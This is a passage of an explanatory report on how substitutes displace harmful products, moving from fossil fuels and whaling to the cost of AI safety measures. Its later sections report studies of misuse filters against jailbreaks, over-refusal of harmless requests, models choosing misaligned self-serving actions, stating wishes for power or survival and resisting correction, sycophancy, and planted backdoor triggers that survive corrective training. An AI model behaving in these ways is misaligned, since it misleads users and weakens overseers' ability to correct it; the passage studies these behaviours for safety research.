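Fulghum and colleagues estimate that fossil generation would have been 30 percent higher in 2025 if wind and solar had not grown since 2000. Wind and solar produced about 5,500 terawatt-hours that year, 30 percent of the roughly 18,200 from fossil fuels. The estimate therefore matches the first row of the table, where fossil plants would have generated every unit of power that wind and solar supplied.

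Fulghum and colleagues estimate that electric vehicles displaced 1.8 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, based on what other vehicles would have burned. Yet world supplies of oil, coal and gas all reached records that year, according to Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. Charging the additional electric vehicles accounted for 66 of the 849 terawatt-hours of growth in electricity demand, so some of the demand that kept coal plants running came from replacing oil.

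### York's estimates

York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, used the records of about 130 countries from 1960 to 2009 to estimate how much fossil energy each unit of alternative energy had displaced. In simplified form, the regression is

F(i,t) = β × N(i,t) + controls(i,t) + c(i) + y(t) + ε(i,t)

- F(i,t) is fossil energy per person in country i and year t.
- N(i,t) is energy per person from all other sources.
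- The controls stand for demand. They include national income per person and, in some versions, the share of people living in cities, the size of manufacturing, and the ratio of children and old people to everyone else.
- c(i) and y(t) allow for differences between countries and between years, as in Dugoua's equation, and ε(i,t) is what remains.

β would be −1 if every unit of alternative energy displaced a unit of fossil energy, and 0 if alternatives only added to the total.

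| Energy measured | Controls | β | Alternative units needed to displace one fossil unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Income only | −0.089 | 11 |
| Electricity | All | −0.079 | 13 |
| All energy | Income only | −0.128 | 8 |
| All energy | All | −0.219 | 4.6 |

Nuclear power displaced the most fossil electricity, with coefficients of −0.163 and −0.221, and hydropower displaced about half as much. The coefficients for wind, solar and other renewables were slightly positive but not statistically different from zero. York cautions that these sources made up less than 4 percent of non-fossil energy at the time, too little to judge their effect.

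The regression controls for income, so β measures displacement against expected fossil use. This is the more generous of the two ways to count displacement, but the result is still low. A β of −0.089 implies that without the 5,500 terawatt-hours from wind and solar in 2025, fossil generation would have been less than 3 percent higher, while Fulghum and colleagues put the figure at 30 percent.

York's figure is probably too low, because income and the other controls cannot capture every reason demand grows. Suppose air conditioning becomes popular in a country and raises demand by 100 units, which the government meets with 50 units of hydropower and 50 of coal. Without the dams it would have burned 100 units of coal, so the dams displaced coal one for one. But hydropower and coal both rise in the data, which pushes the estimate of β towards zero or above it. The figure could also be off in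 the other direction, because if cheap hydropower makes a country richer and the country then burns more oil, the extra oil is counted in the regression as an effect of income.

*Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?* (Sikirica, 2024) later re-estimated the effect for 146 countries up to 2021 and again found that alternatives only partly displaced fossil fuels. Alternatives replaced more fossil fuel in countries with a middling position in world trade than in the richest ones. Most of the years studied came before solar power was cheap and plentiful. Fossil fuels met 67 percent of the growth in electricity demand in 2010–2014, 29 percent in 2020–2024 and none in 2025.

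### Whale oil and kerosene

In the early nineteenth century, Americans and Europeans burned whale oil in lamps. Refiners then began making kerosene for lamps, first from coal and later from petroleum. *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, by Messinger and Trembath, quotes a historian who wrote in 1938 that petroleum had given "life to the few remaining whales". People who expect new technology to solve environmental problems often repeat the claim.

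Kerosene helped end the use of whale oil for lighting, but it was the last of several substitutes. By 1860, total sales revenue from lard oil was nearly as high as from sperm whale oil, a turpentine-based fuel called camphene had about a tenth of the market for lighting and lubrication, and many cities lit their streets with coal gas. By then, the yearly catch of sperm whales had been falling for two decades.

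Some of that decline may have had nothing to do with substitutes. *Whale blubber and horse manure* points out that whale oil production fell about ten years before the whaling fleet reached its largest size, which suggests that whalers were trying as hard as ever but finding fewer whales. During the American Civil War, Northern owners kept their ships in port for fear of Confederate raiders. Messinger and Trembath reply that the number of sperm whales had fallen only modestly. Even if scarcity and the war caused the early decline, kerosene mattered afterward because it had taken so much of the market that rebuilding the fleet was not worthwhile. The remaining American whalers relied mainly on selling baleen, the flexible plates in some whales' mouths, which kerosene could not replace.

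Far more whales died in the following century. According to *Modern Whaling* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997), whalers killed over 350,000 in the nineteenth century and well over a million between 1904 and 1978. Two inventions caused the increase. In the 1860s the Norwegian Svend Foyn mounted a cannon with an explosive harpoon on a small steamship, which could catch blue and fin whales that were too fast and strong for men in rowing boats. The ship needed a crew of only six to twelve, so Norwegians could make money selling an inferior oil in a shrinking market. In the early twentieth century, chemists learned to turn liquid oils into solid fats by adding hydrogen. Whale oil treated this way had no fishy taste, and manufacturers used it in soap and margarine.

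Kerosene had lowered the cost of the substitute for whale oil in lighting (S in the switching condition). Foyn's ship then lowered the cost of whale oil itself (H), and hydrogenation created buyers who could not use kerosene instead.

In a 2017 paper that The New Republic quotes, York argues that fossil fuels helped create modern whaling, through powered ships and harpoon cannons. Messinger and Trembath accept that the oil age led to a peak catch of sperm whales three times as high as before. But the first steam catchers carried a stoker to feed the boiler, and diesel engines came later. Cheap kerosene for lamps did not cause the later slaughter, but the industrial growth that produced kerosene also produced better ways to hunt whales and new things to make from them.

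### Limits that whalers could avoid

Early Antarctic whalers needed sheltered bays to cut up their catch, and the best bays were in British territory. British governors could therefore limit the number of licences and forbid the hunting of calves. In 1925 the first factory ship with a stern ramp let whalers winch whole whales aboard and work on the open sea without a licence. Antarctic catches rose from 10,488 whales that year to 40,201 in 1931.

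So much oil then reached the market that Norway told its fleet to stay home for a season, and the catch fell to 9,572. It was back up to 46,039 by 1937–38. Germany and Japan had built their own fleets by then, and the Japanese in particular refused to accept quotas.

The International Whaling Commission, which governments set up in 1946, had two weaknesses. Any member could exempt itself from a new rule by objecting, and in 1954 a single Dutch objection defeated a plan to protect blue whales in part of the Antarctic. The commission also set one quota for several species, with one blue whale counting as two fin whales or six sei whales. Whalers hunted the most valuable species until it was scarce, then moved to the next. They killed more than 80,000 whales in one year in the 1960s, according to Chemistry World's *A reminder that technological developments aren’t sufficient to solve environmental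 problems*.

The commission protected blue whales in 1965, adopted a quota for each species in 1970, and suspended commercial whaling from 1986. Davis and colleagues attribute the decline in whaling partly to these measures and partly to the scarcity of whales. Messinger and Trembath give more credit to substitutes. They quote chemists at a 1971 lubricants conference who thought replacements for sperm oil were already as good and as cheap. Congress passed its law to protect marine mammals a year later.

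Another view at the same conference was that few of the replacements matched all of sperm oil's qualities. The order of events is also weak evidence, because lubricant makers in 1971 could see the limits tightening and had reason to look for an alternative. Cheap substitutes probably made the suspension easier for governments to accept. The suspension matters in its own right now that several species are recovering, because whales become cheaper to hunt as they become more numerous.

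### Why the old product keeps its buyers

Economists call it a rebound when people use more of something because it has become cheaper. A small model shows how a rebound limits displacement. Suppose a substitute and an old product do the same job and sell at one price, as solar and coal power do in a wholesale electricity market. For each $1 fall in the price, producers of the old product cut their output by a units, and buyers use b more units in total. If N units of the substitute enter the market,

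fall in price = N ÷ (a + b)

fall in the old product = N × a ÷ (a + b)

With N at 100, the result depends on how producers and buyers respond.

| a | b | Fall in price | Fall in the old product | Rise in total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | $2.50 | 75 | 25 |
| 10 | 30 | $2.50 | 25 | 75 |
| 2.5 | 10 | $8.00 | 20 | 80 |

In the second row, buyers have many uses for a cheaper product, as soap and margarine makers had for whale oil. In the third, producers such as the owners of old coal plants have already paid for their equipment, so they keep selling even when the price falls far. York suggests that such equipment and the political power of the fossil fuel industry together explain much of the low displacement in the regression.

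Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price, such as a rising population. If it grows by g units at the old price, then

change in the old product = (g − N) × a ÷ (a + b)

If g is 120 in the first row, sales of the old product rise by 15, but without the substitute they would have risen by 90. The substitute has displaced 75 units compared with that higher figure, and none compared with last year's sales. People harmed by the old product are worse off than they were last year, but much better off than they would have been.

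### When total use falls

In this model, use of the old product falls only if the substitute's output grows by more units than total demand does. That growth, as a percentage of total supply, is the substitute's growth rate multiplied by its market share. In 2015 wind and solar supplied 4.5 percent of the world's electricity, so growth of 17 percent a year would have added only 0.8 percent to total supply, well short of the usual growth in demand. By 2025 their share was 17.3 percent, and the same growth rate would add 2.9 percent.

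All clean sources together now supply about 43 percent of electricity and have recently grown by 7.6 percent a year, which adds 3.2 percent to total supply. Demand has to grow more slowly than that for fossil generation to fall. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) reports that demand grew by 2.8 percent in 2025 but forecasts growth of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027. It also forecasts that carbon dioxide emissions from power generation will rise by 1 percent in 2026, partly because the war with Iran has made gas expensive and some countries have gone back to coal.

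The fall of 38 terawatt-hours in 2025 was small enough for one country's weather to matter. Fulghum and colleagues estimate that cooler weather than in 2024 saved India 32 terawatt-hours of electricity. Their longer forecast is more robust. Even if demand grows by 4 percent a year, fossil generation would rise only slightly through the early 2030s, and if demand grows more slowly, it would start to decline.

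Some countries have already passed this point. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, clean generation grew 1.8 times as fast as demand from 2022 to 2025. Pakistan reduced fossil generation while its demand grew by 4.5 percent a year, largely because households and businesses bought their own solar panels. By contrast, Indonesia, Thailand and Saudi Arabia met most of their demand growth with fossil fuels.

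A substitute that displaces the old product in one market may also free it for use in another. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that clean electricity met only about 40 percent of the growth in the world's total energy demand in 2025. Factories, ships and aircraft still depend heavily on fossil fuels. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4 percent fall in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year. It attributes the fall to solar and wind power as well as the war, but a 1.9 percent drop in emissions from oil is probably a short-lived response to the disruption. Clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline in emissions.

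Old equipment also has to be shut down. The Energy Transitions Commission considers closing old plants the main task where most new power plants are already clean, especially for coal plants in Asia, which generates 82 percent of the world's coal power. Unless clean power costs less than running these plants, they will operate until they wear out or a government intervenes.

York concludes that a carbon tax or another direct restraint on fossil fuels would reduce their use more than expanding the alternatives would. A tax raises the cost of every use of the fuel, including future uses. A binding cap limits use more strictly, because producers cannot sell more than the cap allows even if they cut prices. Under such a cap, a cheaper substitute does not reduce use further by itself, but it lowers the price of permits, which makes it easier for governments to agree on a lower cap, as they did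 with CFCs.

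## What safety costs in AI systems, and whether the cost is falling

An AI developer deciding whether to add a safeguard faces a choice much like that of a refiner deciding whether to stop using lead. The system with the safeguard is the substitute, and the same system without it is the harmful product. The difference between them is the safety tax, which many researchers call the alignment tax. It includes the extra money, computing and developers' time needed to make an AI system safer, as well as any delay or loss of capability that results. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because the burden is not only financial.

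The cost of one widely studied filter against misuse fell by more than 90% in about a year. Safety training has also become cheaper in some respects, but its costs are harder to compare.

### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | Example | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research | Staff and computers needed to develop a safeguard and build it into a model | Once per method or model |
| Lost capability | The model solves fewer mathematics problems after safety training | In every use that needs the lost skill |
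| Computing per query | A second program checks each answer | In every use |
| Refusals of harmless requests | A student gets no help with chemistry homework | Occasionally, but the user loses the whole answer |
| Delay | The company holds back a finished model for testing | Once per release |

Training and research are fixed costs, like the conversion cost K in the switching condition, so they weigh most on small developers. A safeguard that costs $2 million to develop adds 0.02 cents to each query if the model answers 10 billion of them, and 20 cents if it answers 10 million.

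Lost capability can sometimes be measured by the extra computing needed to make up for it. Suppose a safer model matches the original's score only if it attempts every task twice and the developer keeps the better answer. The tax is then 100 percent, because the computing bill doubles. If no number of attempts closes the gap, the loss cannot be expressed as a computing cost.

Delay can cost more than everything else in the table. Suppose a model costs $50 million a month to run and earns $100 million a month for ten months before a successor replaces it. A safeguard that adds 1 percent to the running cost would cost $5 million over the model's life. Delaying the model's release by one month would cost $50 million if the successor still arrived on its original date, because the developer would lose $100 million in revenue and save $50 million in running costs. Researchers who study safety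 training usually report test scores and computer time, which do not capture the cost of delay.

### Why the usual formula misleads

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the standard definition:

safety tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

The score comes from a test of general ability, such as mathematics or following instructions. Safety training here means extra training in which a model practises responding safely to harmful requests, often by refusing them. The formula doesn't include how much safer the model became, so a method that barely improves safety can still look good by this measure.

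Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They trained it on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal, in which the model refuses after a short fixed thought, or SafeChain, in which it reasons at length first. They then gave it three mathematics and science tests and 1,000 harmful prompts.

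| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers | Tax by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before it learned to reason | 40.76 | 16.70% | – |
| Reasoning model | 63.40 | 60.40% | – |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80% | 30.91 |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80% | 7.09 |

By the formula, SafeChain's safety tax is less than a quarter of DirectRefusal's. But the two methods don't achieve the same level of safety, since the model trained with SafeChain still gives harmful answers to almost a third of the prompts, while the one trained with DirectRefusal does so less than 1 percent of the time. Dividing each tax by the reduction in harmful answers does not make them comparable, because removing the last few harmful answers may weaken reasoning more than removing the first few. DirectRefusal's tax was large by any measure, since DirectRefusal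 left the model reasoning worse than the ordinary model from which its developers had built it.

The safety score also has weaknesses. Huang and colleagues give a request for a Spanish swear word as an example of a harmful question. A developer might be happy for a model to answer it, and would count a refusal as a loss of usefulness.

A fairer method sets a safety target first and then measures how much capability a model loses in reaching it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines the tax this way. The target also has to limit refusals of harmless requests, or a model that refuses everything would pass. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

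### Misuse filters: from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These programs sort text into permitted and dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version cut the success rate of 10,000 simulated attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that its figure for the computing required assumes efficient software, for example software that reuses work on repeated text.

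| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Added refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Basis for the computing figure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Estimate for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
| Basis for the refusal figure | 5,000 sampled conversations | One month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

For a company that spends $1 billion a year answering queries, the cost of the extra computing would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. The share of harmless requests that the filters block would fall from about one in 260 to one in 2,000. The earlier refusal figure is uncertain, because 0.38 percent of 5,000 conversations is only 19, and Anthropic found that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

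Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how engineers reduced the computing its safety filters need. They first replaced separate checks on questions and answers with one check that reads both together. This more than halved successful attempts to get past the filters, but raised computing by 50 percent. They then added an initial check that uses much less computing. It screens everything and passes only what looks suspicious to the combined check.

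average cost = cost of cheap check + share flagged × cost of thorough check

Suppose, using invented figures, that the cheap check adds 0.1 percent to the cost of every query and flags one query in 20, and that the thorough check adds 20 percent to the cost of each flagged query. The average added cost is then 0.1 + 0.05 × 20, or 1.1 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in which the cheap check flagged about 5.5 percent of traffic. That check costs so little because it reads numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. It can also be oversensitive, because a harmless query that it flags goes to a more careful check instead of being refused immediately.

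The two computing figures come from different models, so the comparison could be misleading. But Cunningham and colleagues also compared the systems directly and found that the new one used 3.5 percent as much computing as the old. Multiplying 23.7 percent by 3.5 percent gives about 0.8 percent, which agrees with Anthropic's estimate.

Protection did not get worse as the cost fell. In more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all the forbidden questions. The filters are therefore better evidence that the safety tax is falling than most comparisons of safety training, although Anthropic was measuring its own product. The saving came from redesign rather than accumulated production, so it can't be used to predict further falls from a learning curve. The 1 percent figure also leaves out the research effort behind the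 filters, and the paper lists 27 authors.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes extending the same principle to whole AI systems. A developer would reserve slow, expensive and very safe systems for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If 0.5 percent of tasks cost ten times as much as usual, the total cost rises by 4.5 percent. The approach depends on recognising dangerous tasks in advance, because a misclassified one gets no extra protection.

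Some safeguards need a model whose reasoning people can follow. Running a smaller model for longer can make its written reasoning easier to check, but this takes more computing and slightly reduces capability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls these two drawbacks the "monitorability tax".

### Safety training that preserves reasoning

Several research groups have tried to reduce the losses that Huang and colleagues found. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the wording of the training examples caused the losses. These examples usually come from another AI model or from people, so their style differs from that of the model being trained. Xie and colleagues had the model restate each example in its own words, kept the original where the restatement rambled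 or commented on the task, and trained the model on the result.

They used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's model, and three sets of examples. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests and 38.3 on three safety tests.

| Examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, model's wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, model's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
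| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The R1-ACT row is the fairest comparison because its two versions have equal safety scores. Rewording cut the tax there by more than half, from 36.7 points to 15.5, but that is still a considerable loss. Both R1-ACT versions also did poorly on a fourth safety test, giving harmful answers to about 40 percent of prompts, compared with less than 2 percent for both DirectRefusal versions.

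Sun and colleagues changed the training procedure instead of the examples. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction g that most quickly improves its safety score. Some of that movement may disturb parameters that matter for other skills. The researchers use a few hundred general questions to estimate the directions that matter for being helpful and truthful, u₁ and u₂, and then subtract them:

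new step = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ have length 1 and are at right angles, and g·u₁ measures how far g points along u₁. In two dimensions, if g is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the new step is (0, 4), which still moves the model towards safety but not along the protected direction. The protection is exact only for very small steps, and only for skills that the sample questions represent.

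Two stages of ordinary safety training cut the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 64.33 to 51.94, while the new procedure cut it only to 63.96. The smaller drop did not come from weaker safety on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, where the model scored 97.14 with the new procedure and 95.53 with ordinary training. But the new procedure lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than ordinary training did, from 73.50 to 70.64 compared with 72.14.

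The procedure also takes longer than ordinary safety training. In the researchers' comparison, it took 2 hours 56 minutes, against 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours 5 minutes for an older remedy, mixing in general training material. The developer pays for the extra training time once and avoids some of the capability loss that would affect every user, which is worthwhile for a model with many users.

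*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar correction, but only when a safety step would reduce reasoning performance. It also trains on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems at the same time. Its models are versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

| Model size, parameters | General ability before | General ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
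| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | 30.98 | 82.66 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 44.03 | 92.80 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 65.80 | 94.28 |

These results show almost no loss. The small differences mean little because one of the five general tests, the AIME mathematics contest, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the five-test average by 0.67 points. That is more than the 14-billion-parameter model's gain. In the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

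The effect on refusals was much larger. On harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from 4.67 percent to 22.33 percent. Without special training on harmless examples, the rate was 47.67 percent. These rates are not comparable with the 0.05 percent for Anthropic's filters, because ordinary traffic contains few such difficult requests. They show that a method can almost eliminate the loss of reasoning and still make a model less useful by causing it to refuse harmless requests.

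### Teaching safe behaviour earlier

Safety training usually comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model later behaves. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with about 1 percent of the text made up of invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision and act well.

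The researchers then described situations to each model and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. The standard model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the model with the added documents 9 percent. In situations the documents had not covered, the rates were 40 and 6 percent. The models still differed after both had gone through the same later training, with rates of 34 and 9 percent when they were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

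A full training run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so 1 percent more text adds roughly 200 hours, not counting the cost of writing millions of documents. The average score on seven general tests fell from 49 percent to 45 percent. It was 47 percent when the researchers added documents only near the end of pretraining, which takes about a tenth as many documents.

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. That seems to understate the loss for the version with documents throughout, which dropped 11 points on each of two tests, one of easy science questions and one of everyday physical reasoning. But they trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance. Recovering a few points of capability may also be easier than correcting a disposition the model acquired at the start.

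### When the tax is negative

Safety training sometimes raises a model's scores. Canale cites an experiment in which training on human feedback reduced the abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, but improved those with 13 billion and 52 billion on tests without worked examples. The experimenters called this an "alignment bonus". The feedback rewarded helpful answers as well as harmless ones, so the result shows that a developer can train for both and end up with a more useful product, but not that learning to refuse made the larger models more able.

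The gain at 1.5 billion parameters in *SAVeR²* is similarly ambiguous, because the training covered mathematics and programming as well as safety. *SafeChain* reported that its examples improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of their tests.

Some definitions of the safety tax exclude negative values, which would represent improvements. *SAVeR²* counts any improvement as a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety training. Canale's formula allows both positive and negative values, so it can record a loss or a gain.

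### Higher costs outside English

The same safeguard can reduce helpfulness more for some users than for others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four large models with versions that had lost the ability to refuse. It gave both versions of each model 300 harmless but sensitive-looking requests in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. The cost in a language is the share of comparisons in which the version that could not refuse gave the better answer.

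The cost was generally higher outside English, and many of the other languages also gained less protection from safety training. Chinese gained about as much protection as English in most of the models, but its cost was still higher.

Refusals explain only part of the gap in helpfulness. On two of the three sets of requests, the gap remained even though refusal rates differed little between languages. The safer model answered, but often with less practical detail. Anthropic's 0.05 percent figure covers only blocked requests, so it would not include this kind of loss.

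One of the models, Qwen3-32B, lost little usefulness to safety training in several languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that barely took effect outside English. The model was more useful in those languages because it was less safe, so treating the small loss as a success would be the same error that the usual formula can lead to.

The method measures how often people get a worse answer, but not how much worse, because a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. It also relies on AI to translate and judge, though the researchers compared the AI's judgements with human ones.

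### How safety effort grows with model size

Small models are cheap to experiment on, but developers sell large ones. In October 2026, Canale published an attempt to measure how the effort of correcting a fault changes with a model's size:

B(N) = a × N^α

In the relation B = aN^α, B is the effort needed to bring the fault below a fixed limit, N is the number of parameters, and a is a constant. If α is 0.5, a model 100 times as large needs 10 times the effort. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to the model, the share spent on safety falls to a tenth of what it was. If α is above 1, that share rises as models get larger.

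Canale first reanalysed existing data on training spam detectors to resist deliberately altered messages. The other experiments gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of every size the same corrective training. A correction counted only if the model's MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its starting value, so safety and capability are both roughly fixed in these figures. Effort here means the amount of computing used.

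| Fault | Largest model, parameters | α | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detectors misled by altered messages | 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| Choosing false answers | 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stating a wish for power, wealth or survival, or resisting correction | 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
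| Planted hidden behaviour, trigger known | 14 billion | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Planted hidden behaviour, trigger unknown | 14 billion | Could not estimate | – |

Correcting the first three faults takes a smaller share of the budget as the budget grows. For agreeing with the user, the share could be falling or rising, and adding two more training runs at the largest size lowered the estimate only to 0.83.

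The figure for false answers is probably too favourable, because larger models started much closer to the 10 percent limit. Before any correction, 12 percent of answers were false at 72 billion parameters, compared with 53 percent at the smallest size. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's own error rate, α rose from 0.09 (on a slightly different reading of the same runs) to 0.57.

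The advantage of size also weakens among the larger models. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, α is 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for stated wishes, with wide margins of error. The trend may therefore not hold for much larger models, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced ones.

The total cost of safety depends most on the fault whose correction grows most expensive as models get larger. Suppose that, as models grow, correcting nine faults takes a shrinking share of the budget and correcting a tenth takes a growing share. Correcting the tenth may cost almost nothing in small models, but it eventually costs more than correcting the other nine combined.

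### Failures without a known price

Of Canale's experiments, the one with a planted behaviour comes closest to testing a severe failure that a developer has not noticed. Canale trained each model to respond in a fixed way to a trigger, then tried to remove that behaviour. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every model size. When the trigger was left out, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five sizes. Canale could not estimate α because most of the models never reached the target. In this artificial design, the corrective training could counteract the behaviour but not edit it directly, so the experiment does not show how hard it would be to remove a hidden fault that arose naturally.

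A developer in that position faces a safety tax that is unknown rather than high. Training against every fault that the tests detect can bring the measured failure rate to zero while undetected faults remain. The effects on computing, test scores and refusals would all look acceptable, but none of them would show what it takes to be confident that the model is safe.

The other measurements also concern particular safeguards on existing models. Anthropic's classifiers block help with certain weapons but are not meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers. Tice and colleagues asked models to choose between two described actions, and these models were too weak to carry out a complicated deception. Most of the studies of safety training used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

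*Safety tax functions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests treating the safety tax as varying with a technology's capability. On one path, developers face a difficult period, solve the problem and then spend little on safety. On another, they spend a steady share of their resources on it indefinitely. Filters on today's models are cheap, which is consistent with either path. Developers would need a reliable way to find hidden failures in more capable models before they could estimate the cost of preventing them.

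## The case for making safe AI the cheaper choice, and the models that test it

Filters against misuse now add about 1 percent to a developer's computing bill, while the cost of preventing failures that tests cannot detect is unknown. Jacob Steinhardt's 2026 essay proposes making safe behaviour cheaper and unsafe behaviour easier to detect. He thinks most people with technical skills choose either safety research inside a company, which leaves its commercial pressures unchanged, or politics, where they have to compete with experienced operators. He wants more of them to build technology that changes what companies and governments can do, which he thinks would be more useful.

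Steinhardt would rely mainly on measurement. Oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane until satellite images could trace a leak to a particular site. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the European Union requires imported fossil fuels to meet standards verified by satellite. For AI, Steinhardt wants public scores for faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He also wants standard tests that anyone can repeat, because under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, developers are expected to evaluate their models but can largely decide how.

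Steinhardt's discussion of cost is mostly about the cost of oversight. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, often spends person-months on one set of tests. Transluce, where Steinhardt works, makes software to speed up such work, so he has a stake in the argument. He hopes testing will follow a learning curve, as solar panels did, but concedes that few customers yet pay for tests of complicated failures. He also wants secure hardware and cryptographic proofs that would let outsiders inspect a model without copying it.

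Cheaper oversight does little to lower S, the cost of the safe system, beyond reducing what a developer spends on testing. It has a larger effect on the other side of the switching condition, where better tests can raise T and L, because a regulator can tax or forbid only what it can detect and a victim needs evidence to win in court. Most of Steinhardt's programme would therefore make rules easier to write and enforce, even where they are still needed.

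### Pasteurised milk as a precedent

Steinhardt's examples of falling costs are solar power and pasteurised milk. People sought laws on milk before, during and after the fall in cost. In 1890 the New Jersey Medical Society appointed forty physicians to study the milk supply, and for two years they sought a law to put dairies under scientific supervision. They had little success and decided to supervise milk production themselves, as Rhodes (1912) recounts in *A Brief History of the Medical Milk Commission in the United States*.

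The philanthropist Nathan Straus supplied pasteurised milk through depots in New York City, which had fed 25,000 babies by 1912. Critics said that heated milk caused scurvy and rickets, and Straus (1912), in *Correspondence*, offered $1,000 for any proven case. Straus combined charity and lower prices with calls for regulation. *The Outside World*, a news column, reports that in 1897 he told a convention of mayors that selling untreated milk for children amounted to wholesale murder, and asked them to extend the powers of their boards of health.

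The cost of converting delayed pasteurisation in smaller places. *Safe Milk* (1920) reports that cities could by then get clean milk fairly easily, while small communities often used too little milk to justify installing the equipment. The mandatory standards that Steinhardt describes came after pasteurisation had become cheap. The lower cost made it practical to extend the requirement to dairies that had no commercial reason to convert.

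### Does a low price remove the need for political will?

Some supporters of this approach go further than Steinhardt and argue that cheap AI safety could spread even if the subject becomes a partisan fight, because solar power had become cheap enough by the 2010s to spread without much political support. The history of solar only partly supports this argument, because political support had come earlier, when Japanese taxpayers and German electricity customers paid for much of the fall in cost.

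Those who hope to make safe AI the cheaper choice also underrate what governments already do. Almost everything on sale has to meet some safety standard that makes it more expensive than it could be. Governments forced lead out of petrol while it was still the cheaper way to raise octane. Whether they would do the same for AI depends on how seriously they take the danger and on whether a workable safer system exists when they need it. Research that cuts the cost of safety makes such a system more likely, however seriously governments take the danger.

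### A model of developers who choose how much safety to buy

Developers respond to each other as well as to prices, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of that competition. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

- p is the system's performance, and X_p is the computing spent on it.
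- s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, and X_s is the computing spent on safety. Odds of 9 mean a 90 percent chance of no disaster, or s ÷ (1 + s).
- A and B measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β how quickly the results grow with more of it.
- θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

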